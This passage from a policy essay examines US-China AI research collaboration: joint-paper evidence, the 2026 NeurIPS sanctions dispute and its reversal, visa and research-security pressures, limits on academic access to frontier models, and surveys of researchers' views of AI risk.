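This result makes a complete break unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the split that Zhang and colleagues describe. NeurIPS papers are a small and selective sample, and well-connected researchers may keep working together after others have stopped. Judging whether 141 is high or low for countries of this size would also require knowing how many papers each country wrote with all the others. According to an analysis by AI World reported in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China overtook the United States in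 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. A steady number of joint papers would then be a shrinking share of Chinese researchers' work at the conference.

### Whether joint papers are better

If American and Chinese researchers do better work together, both governments have a selfish reason to let them continue. The main evidence comes from *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues), which analysed about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who in many sciences heads the laboratory. A paper counted as joint if its last author was in one of the two countries and at least one co-author was in the other.

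Joint papers tend to have more authors, and Chinese-led ones come more often from top institutions, so a simple comparison of citations would be unfair. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched each joint paper with others published in the same year, with the same team size and a last author from the same institution, and compared citations over each paper's first two years. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations throughout the study period. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but was a clear advantage in the last five years. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the five leading AI conferences, which use double-blind review.

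Researchers choose their partners and projects. Because working with someone twelve time zones away is inconvenient, they may do it mostly when they have an unusually good idea or an unusually able colleague. Those papers would attract more citations even if the collaboration itself added nothing. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the joint papers were still cited more. But the head of a laboratory may still give the most promising projects to the foreign partnership.

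Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how much such hidden differences can matter. International papers had 47 per cent higher odds than others of being among the 5 per cent most cited of their year, after allowing for team size, company co-authors, year and subfield. When the researchers also allowed for how well a paper's topics matched its country's existing strengths, the advantage fell to 24 per cent. Differences they did not control for might explain some or all of the rest.

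A joint paper also has an audience in both countries, because its American and Chinese authors' colleagues will all hear about it. AlShebli and colleagues checked whether citations from home explained their result by excluding American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones. The check still counts Chinese citations of American-led papers with a Chinese co-author. Those citations can reflect wider publicity, which is a benefit of collaboration but is different from better science.

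AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States may have more to lose from restrictions than China. American researchers had the greatest impact when they worked with Chinese partners, among the countries compared. Chinese researchers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. The selection problem applies to these comparisons too. Even if the benefits are real, they only give governments a reason to tolerate joint research, which need not involve any discussion of AI's dangers.

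### Concentration in a few countries

AI research is international, but most of it takes place in a handful of countries. Zhou and colleagues found that the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany and France produced 60 per cent of the papers in their collection. Leading researchers are probably even more concentrated. Carnegie China estimates that 40.6 per cent of them worked in China in 2025 and 34.2 per cent in the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

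Hung found that concentration increased significantly between 2013 and 2025, as measured by the sum of the squares of countries' shares, which rises when a few countries dominate. The United States, China and the present EU members together wrote 62 per cent of AI papers in 2000 and 60 per cent in 2025, but China's share of that total rose from about a twelfth to well over half.

The leading countries also specialise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the United States was relatively strong in a wide range of topics, including language processing and robotics. China concentrated on computer vision and classical statistical methods, and Japan on robotics and manufacturing. These differences could make partners more useful to one another, but they could also make agreement harder if researchers in language models and computer vision worry about different failures. However, the data end in 2021,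 and the United States and China have since put enormous effort into language models.

Concentration makes an agreement on research practices easier, because an agreement among a few national research communities could cover most of the published work. It also strengthens the objection that a small group of countries would be setting rules for the rest.

### AI safety papers

Figures for AI research as a whole are only indirect evidence about the smaller group of researchers who study AI's risks. Most of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS could be about making models faster or cheaper. If frontier safety research is newer in China, as Sheehan notes, there have probably been fewer potential Chinese partners.

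The large publication studies don't show how international AI safety research is, because they treat AI as one field or divide it in other ways. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into five subfields, such as computer vision and machine learning, none of which was safety. It found that collaboration patterns differ considerably between subfields. In machine learning, for instance, international work was relatively concentrated, while work with industry was more dispersed. There is therefore no good reason to assume that safety research follows the average pattern.

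Counting safety papers properly would be difficult. The count would depend on whether, for example, a paper on making image recognition more reliable is classed as safety research, and a broad definition could make the field look many times larger and more international than a narrow one. Companies also do much of the research on the most advanced models, and if Hung is right about their publishing habits, some of it never enters the databases.

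Authors' choice of words can also skew keyword searches. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of several thousand computer science papers from before and after 2018. Security-sensitive vocabulary became less common in papers with authors in China, although it became more common in computer science worldwide. These preliminary results suggest that some researchers now describe their work in blander terms. If so, a keyword search for papers on cyberattacks or other dangerous uses of AI might miss Chinese and joint research more often than American research.

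Any count of joint safety papers would also be small enough to mislead. If one NeurIPS paper in fifty were about safety, and American–Chinese collaboration were as common among safety papers as in the rest of the conference, the two countries would have produced about three joint safety papers at the conference in 2025. A single pair of researchers could double that total in a productive year.

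## How sanctions, visas and travel limits affect research ties

The second premise of the case for expert influence is that the research community withstands political pressure. Counts of joint papers are a poor test of this because they reflect broken ties only after a delay and omit projects that researchers decided not to start. A dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS in March 2026 provides better evidence because researchers had to decide within days whether to keep working for the conference.

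### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the conference, published its 2026 handbook. In a new clause, the foundation said that US law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It would therefore refuse their papers. The clause linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces economic sanctions.

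That link caused most of the trouble because the tool covers several lists with very different consequences. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose American assets the US government freezes and with whom Americans may not do business. Another list covers companies that the United States connects with China's military. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, this second list includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and it only stops Americans from trading the companies' shares. The handbook seemed to bar them anyway, along with AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk.

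The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on 25 March by urging all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reported that the federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the list when deciding on promotions.

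A larger body, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), joined in the next day. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). On 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to other conferences. It also announced that papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would not count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. However, CAST promised in its *Statement* (2026) to recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies had evaluated them fairly.

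Some researchers had already refused to work for the conference. The Wire China reported that Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing, though nobody has published a count. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a professor in Illinois who declined to review. These names need checking because they come from an AI-generated summary that also puts Huawei on the wrong sanctions list. There is better evidence for the refusal that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March. Xuan, who had no connection with a sanctioned institution or country, said the policy "unfairly harms researchers", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

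The organisers reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. They apologised in NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) and explained that the link covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. They blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said they had never meant to exceed their legal obligations. The revised rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars papers only from SDNs and from anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. The conference will consider papers from institutions on the other lists.

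It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. CAST withdrew its funding on the same day as the apology, so the earlier protests probably mattered more. If the clause really was a clerical error, a few emails from well-informed lawyers might have corrected it, though perhaps not within four days.

### Why a conference in Sydney applies American sanctions

American sanctions can apply outside the United States. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency and forbid "US persons" to deal with listed parties. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The NeurIPS Foundation is a Californian corporation, so it has to obey the rules even when it holds its conference abroad.

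Suppose a researcher at an SDN-listed laboratory in Shanghai submits a paper, three people in Berlin review it, and the researcher hopes to present it in Sydney. Although all of this takes place outside the United States, the foundation would still choose the reviewers, relay their comments and publish the paper. If those are services, the foundation would be providing them to a sanctioned party.

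According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has ruled on whether peer review is a service that sanctions forbid, so its status is less certain than the handbook suggests. The law exempts the import and export of information. That exemption clearly protects finished work, but it may not protect the help an author receives in finishing it. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that an organisation could let sanctioned people speak at a public conference under narrow conditions, such as giving them no money or technical assistance. A reviewer who tells an author to run another experiment is arguably giving more assistance than a conference that lets someone speak.

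In 2004, according to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. Journals could then continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. That precedent is encouraging for NeurIPS, but it concerned authors living in embargoed countries, not parties named on the SDN list.

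Organisers have good reason to be cautious where the law is unclear, because OFAC can fine an organisation that breaks the rules by accident. Legal advice to accept too many papers may expose a conference to a large penalty, while overly strict advice loses it some goodwill. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

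Holding the meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta changes who can attend, but not whose papers the foundation may review. Someone who can't get an American visa may be able to get an Australian or French one. Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because of the time an Iranian has to spend applying for American visas. But authors can only state a preference for a site, and the organisers decide. If a site fills up, they allocate places partly at random, taking need into account. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees each accepted paper one registration, for a designated presenter at the site the organisers assign to its poster. After that nobody can change the presenter or the location, so an author who can't get a visa can't send a colleague instead.

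Some critics wanted the foundation itself to leave the United States. Moving would free it from some obligations, though perhaps fewer than they hoped. American reviewers and area chairs would still be bound by US sanctions as US persons, and a foundation in Switzerland or Singapore would have to apply that country's sanctions. The three-site conference also needs staff and volunteers in Atlanta, where American law applies to everyone present.

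### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The closest precedent involved the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the technology a company may receive from the United States. The IEEE then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers, though Huawei's researchers could still submit papers.

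In 2019, the IEEE worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a reviewer employed by Huawei might count as exporting technology to the company. NeurIPS, by contrast, worried in 2026 about what it would be giving to authors. The CCF protested in 2019 too, and the IEEE lifted its restriction within about two weeks, after the Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not forbid this kind of reviewing. The controls explicitly exempt fundamental research.

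The government settled the question in 2019, but in 2026 the foundation reinterpreted its own obligations without any clarification from OFAC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* concludes that the 2026 solution is more fragile, because the foundation could become more cautious again if enforcement tightened. That seems right for SDNs and their affiliates. It is less of a worry for Huawei, because a restriction on trading shares is a poor reason to refuse a paper, and the organisers say their revised policy matches those of the IEEE and other conferences.

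The remaining rule, which applies to the SDN list, still matters. The Wire China described the list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on it, most of which probably never submit machine learning papers. If the United States added a major Chinese university, NeurIPS would have to refuse its researchers' work even if many people objected.

### Chinese participation after the apology

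In April, after the apology, The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count papers from NeurIPS 2026, and there has been no public sign of a change since. The CCF had threatened to delist NeurIPS unless it issued a correction. NeurIPS did so, and the CCF does not seem to have announced any further step.

Individual researchers had to work out what was safe. One at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit was difficult because collaborators in other places and companies had different priorities. A former area chair said that many peers would stay away for fear that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Meanwhile, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

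The conference grew despite the boycott. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 accepted papers in the main track, about 50% more than in 2025. But they give no breakdown by country, and growth elsewhere could hide a large fall in Chinese submissions. Chinese institutions are still involved. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, and Tie-Yan Liu, who leads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes this as the first invited talk in the main programme by a scholar employed at a university or research institute in mainland China, though an invitation to one eminent scientist is little evidence of how doctoral students responded to the boycott in May.

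Submissions to another conference, IJCAI, offer a hint about the students. The CCF had lowered its rating of this long-established international AI conference from A to B, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 per cent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article infers that people have overestimated how much the ratings influence Chinese researchers. However, a B rating still has some value in a promotion review, and submitting to IJCAI didn't mean defying a boycott.

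China had the most registrations of any country at the Bremen conference, 669, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. The organisers accepted 541 Chinese papers, so Chinese researchers had less trouble getting their work into the conference than attending it. Their absence is a loss for governance, because researchers can learn methods from each other's papers but can't find out that way whether they trust each other.

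### The China Initiative

Researchers may also avoid foreign colleagues because they fear that their own government will investigate them. This avoidance is harder to observe than sanctions on institutions. The best-known American example of such investigations is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or posts.

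Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 under the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. MIT Technology Review compiled the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. The department ended the initiative after a review. The department found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

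In the programme's last months, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. These figures may overstate the programme's effect, because frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic and hostility towards Asian Americans were also causing fear at the time. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also have stayed.

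Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in the life sciences, where the National Institutes of Health had begun its own investigations of foreign ties. After the investigations began, American scientists who had previously collaborated with researchers in China became less productive than similar scientists who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation. The study doesn't show that the same thing happened in AI, where public funding matters less and companies can hire researchers who have become nervous about working at universities.

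The evidence from AI is mostly anecdotal. Mengye Ren of New York University, communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China, and that people worried even about giving talks at Chinese universities. The first remark is too strong, since NeurIPS had 141 joint papers that year, but Ren may well be right about the talks. A computer scientist at an American public university said that everyone overreacts out of caution, and that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find.

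This caution could harm advisory work more than ordinary research. Researchers who write a joint paper on image recognition have an obvious innocent purpose and can show an investigator the published result. Someone who discusses dangerous AI capabilities with a Chinese government adviser has less to show. Track II dialogues depend on people willing to have such conversations, and those with family or former classmates in both countries are often the best equipped to have them but also the most likely to be investigated.

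### Visas, research security and travel

Several American rules affect Chinese researchers at once. A 2020 proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which applies civilian research to military ends. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, and a few months later President Trump said that 600,000 of them would be welcome. That September the government introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visas, which companies usually use to hire foreign specialists. Students must choose a doctoral programme five years before they will look for a job, so they can't plan around policies that change so quickly.

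Research-security rules govern what people may do once they have arrived. Scientists who apply for American federal grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and may not belong to foreign recruitment programmes that the government considers malign. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both work in the same American laboratory. Work intended for publication is generally exempt, which protects most academic AI research but is less useful to a company engineer who wants to discuss an unreleased model. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their scientific cooperation agreement but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

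China restricts people in less formal ways. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed over their passports. In 2026 China reportedly barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's $2 billion sale to Meta, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. That case was about a takeover, so it is weak evidence of how China treats scientists who want to attend a conference. The 2025 reports are more relevant, but they rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits cover.

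China's travel limits fall mainly on people at companies that build advanced models, while American visa rules mostly affect students and academics. Both make it particularly difficult for an engineer from DeepSeek to meet one from an American company and discuss how their models fail. Universities can arrange some exchanges without such engineers, but these engineers know the most about the systems that worry governments.

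### Where researchers move

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. A country can keep nearly all its foreign researchers for years after most new ones stop coming, so this drop does not show that the number living there has fallen.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, published at NeurIPS in 2019 and were working at American institutions at the time. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American universities or companies. This is strong evidence against a mass return to China, at least among people who were established before the worst of the US-China tension. The study doesn't cover students who would have come to America in 2022 but stayed in Beijing.

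Those students' choices also affect the figures for the whole field. In MacroPolo's tracker, which counts anyone with an accepted NeurIPS paper as a top researcher, 42 per cent of top researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28 per cent in China. Carnegie China estimates that China had moved ahead by 2025. Few established researchers seem to have left the United States, so China's gain probably came mostly from people who trained at home and stayed, and from the growth of Chinese universities and companies. Visa rules may have encouraged these people to stay, but good jobs would have too.

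These trackers usually identify researchers' origins by where they took their first degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American. They also depend on people submitting to NeurIPS. If many Chinese researchers boycotted the 2026 conference, the next count would wrongly suggest that talent had left China.

The fall in new arrivals may matter more than departures for the network that Haas had in mind. A professor who moved from Beijing to Stanford in 2010 still has former classmates in Chinese laboratories and ministries. If few younger people make the same move, there will be fewer such friendships in twenty years, even if no one ends an existing one now.

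### Bargaining power or dependence

The NeurIPS dispute may show that researchers have bargaining power over the institutions they use. A conference can replace missing papers by accepting others, but it can't easily replace thousands of unpaid reviewers a few weeks before the submission deadline. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* emphasizes this dependence on reviewers. It estimates that institutions in mainland China supply 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers. Even 12 per cent would be hundreds of papers, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with AI World's finding that China presented more papers than any other country in 2025. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also cites an analysis by The Economist in which about half of that year's papers had an author with a Chinese academic background.

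Researchers outside China joined the protest too. Xuan's refusal is a small example of the cross-border support that Haas expected. The organisers came from many countries and had a strong interest in keeping everyone in one conference.

The episode can also be read as showing how much the community depends on states. The protesters won back only what American law had never forbidden. The foundation still refuses papers from SDNs, and the US government decides who they are. In 2019, the IEEE likewise waited for the Commerce Department. In China, CAST and the CCF control money and recognition that researchers need, although they are not ministries and did not issue government orders. An author who wanted to submit in May faced pressure from national institutions in both countries. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny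 to rules formulated by others" in a post that The Wire China quoted.

The second reading fits more of the evidence. Researchers could make a conference drop unnecessary caution because the conference needed them and had no stake in the restriction. They have had little comparable success with visa rules or exit bans, which are set by officials who don't depend on them for peer review. The China Initiative ended after academics protested, but also after a change of president and several failed prosecutions. Researchers' bargaining power with the conference also depended partly on national organisations. The largest organised threat came from Chinese bodies acting for Chinese scientists, and those bodies used the dispute to promote conferences in China.

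The second premise therefore holds only in part. Established ties have survived a good deal of hostility, but new ones have become harder to form, and the contacts most useful for discussing AI risks are among the most vulnerable to these restrictions. Governments could protect some of these contacts with little effort. OFAC can license activities that its sanctions would otherwise forbid, so a licence for joint safety research would spare organisers from guessing what the law allows.

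## What academic researchers know about the most advanced systems, and how far they agree

The argument that researchers in contact across borders can influence their governments rests on two assumptions: that they understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to say what is dangerous, and that experts in different countries would give much the same account. University researchers often lack that understanding, because companies build nearly all of these systems and now disclose little about how they train them. How far experts agree depends a good deal on the question.

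### Who builds the models

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies and universities built another five together, and other organisations built two. OpenAI alone produced 19.

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models released in 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had it withheld. The most common way to release a model in 2025, used for 45 of them, was an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model while the company keeps it on its own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

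These figures are a better guide to who builds advanced models than to who understands AI. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on the list by hand, for reasons such as a record score or many citations. A university can invent an important training method or safety test without releasing a notable model. But a professor can't work out from the general method what data a company used, which behaviour it rewarded, or what its engineers noticed and fixed during development.

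### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can learn a lot about a released model through its API. For example, a group in Nairobi could measure how often the model invents court cases by asking it several thousand legal questions with known answers, then publish the error rate. A group in London could repeat the test, and neither group would need the company's help.

Researchers can also estimate how much computing a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI does this from the type of hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or by counting the arithmetic that the model's design requires. If it lacks the information for either method, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose computing is known. These estimates are useful for enforcing rules such as the European Union's, under which developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model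 trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The estimates get rougher as companies disclose less, and Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons between American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated.

Other tasks need access to the inside of a model or to the company's records. If a government ordered developers to remove from their training data any papers on making viruses more dangerous, inspectors couldn't check compliance just by questioning the model, which might have learned the papers but refuse to discuss them, or might know the subject from other sources. They would need to see the data, or at least examine the model's internal workings. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared American, European and Chinese rules with the technical tools available to enforce them, and found that people without such access had few ways to discover what a model had been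 trained on. They also pointed out that nobody had yet designed tests for many risks, which means that even the company doesn't know whether its model poses them.

Outside researchers can partly test a model for dangerous abilities. They can show that a danger exists by getting a released model to give a novice real help with a virus. A failed attempt shows much less, because the model's safeguards may be blocking an ability that somebody else will find a way to use. The company's own staff can test a version without safeguards.

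Outsiders also have to wait until a model is released to study it. This delay is a serious limitation because one of the industry's biggest worries is that AI will take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can control. A company would probably try automating its research with unreleased models first, so university researchers might not learn about it until months later.

### Open models, government testers and company scientists

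Defenders of the research community reply that academics can study openly released models instead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model that Axios said had "erased America's AI lead", and planned to release its weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* was sceptical of the alarm in Washington, but even a model slightly behind the best would be useful to researchers. With the weights, they can look for the internal features that produce a behaviour, retrain the model, and remove its safeguards to see what it can do.

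When a model is open, researchers can also run tests that the developer didn't run or didn't publish, so missing results are less of an obstacle. Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results with a release over the previous year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

Weights alone don't show what data a model was trained on, but a few developers publish that too. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the data and code behind its OLMo models. One of them matches Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But companies may train their best closed models differently, so findings about OLMo or Kimi may not apply to them.

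Government testers have access to some of the closed models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. By spring 2026 the institute, by then renamed, had also signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. These agreements give a few scientists much of the access that academics lack, but those scientists work for one government, which can classify their tests.

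Company scientists know the most about the most advanced systems, and some still publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, including a tendency to make up facts, and described the results on their blogs (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025).

The two companies tried to formalize such tests in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage, according to Ehsan's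 *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). They may still cooperate in some other way. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The companies lost little access when the deal collapsed, since any customer can use a commercial model through its API. The deal would mainly have provided skilled testers and an obligation to keep testing when it became awkward. Still, two American companies that had already done this once couldn't agree on terms for doing it again, and an American and a Chinese company would presumably find it harder.

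Only part of the knowledge that governance needs exists, and much of it is held outside the open research community. Academics know enough to design tests, draft standards and develop verification methods, and an open model is usually good enough for this work. But they depend on company employees to learn what the newest systems can do. Those employees can join an international network of experts but can't share everything they know.

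### How researchers rate severe risks

The two largest surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of how worried the researchers are. The surveys are *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026).

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
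| Date of the survey | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI preprints |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | About 15 per cent | 7.6 per cent started the survey; the answers analysed come from about 4 per cent |
| Coverage | Authors worldwide; people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond | 92 countries, in English only; 25 per cent worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China |
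| Main question on severe risk | How likely are outcomes as bad as human extinction? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |

In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the 2024 survey, only about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or job losses (7 per cent).

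These results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and still worry more about fake news before the next election. The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it used separate categories for losing control of AI, superintelligent systems, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Adding all of these would raise the figure to at most 12 per cent, and probably less, because one answer could go into several categories.

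Critics object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. Newspapers covering the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, the median answer to most versions of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed that account. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and conceal how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk.

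AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't dominate the sample. It gives less reason to trust the number, since somebody who has barely considered a question may pick 5 per cent simply because it sounds small. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

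Individual estimates also vary widely around the median. For one version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show that learning more would make sceptics more concerned.

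Both large surveys are also old by the standards of the technology. In late 2025 a panel of 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged each more than 5 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a panel is useful for comparing risks but doesn't show what the average researcher thinks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That would be striking if the respondents resembled the wider profession. In the 2024 survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, although someone could think that and still want development to slow.

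### Chinese and Western researchers

No large survey seems to have compared Chinese and Western AI researchers directly, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a theory about rival governments hearing the same advice. The 2023 survey provides some indirect evidence. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task sooner than those who took it in North America, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome were higher than those of respondents as a whole. But this group was not limited to people who studied in China, and many of them now work in the United States. The 2024 survey included about 300 researchers working in China, but only those willing to answer in English.

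There is better evidence on Chinese students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 of them at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of these, 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but about 85 per cent still wanted the government to regulate it. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

Some eminent Chinese scientists are more worried. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua. They were chosen partly because they are outspoken about safety, just as Wasil and Durgin looked for experts who acknowledged extreme risks. These sources therefore show that some prominent scientists in both countries could agree about the risk of losing control of AI, but not how many of their colleagues would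 join them. The prominent scientists probably have more influence on governments than their colleagues do.

Researchers have also shown little interest in the rivalry. In a 2019 survey, machine learning researchers rated reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China well below every other governance challenge on a list of 13. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the question's wording may explain the low rating, because it asked about companies and governments managing the problem, and some respondents may have doubted that they could. In the 2024 survey, though, only 0.2 per cent of respondents, about seven people, named geopolitics as their greatest worry.

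### The safety community and the wider profession

If most researchers worry about misuse and misinformation, governments may be hearing from an unrepresentative group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* studied the people who work on existential risk from AI as a community with its own way of producing knowledge. Its members meet on web forums, get career advice from one another's organisations, make forecasts, write safety papers and enter prize competitions. A student might join one of the community's reading groups, find a job at an AI company through one of its career advisers, and then post research on its forums. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so officials who consult all three may hear the same views each time.

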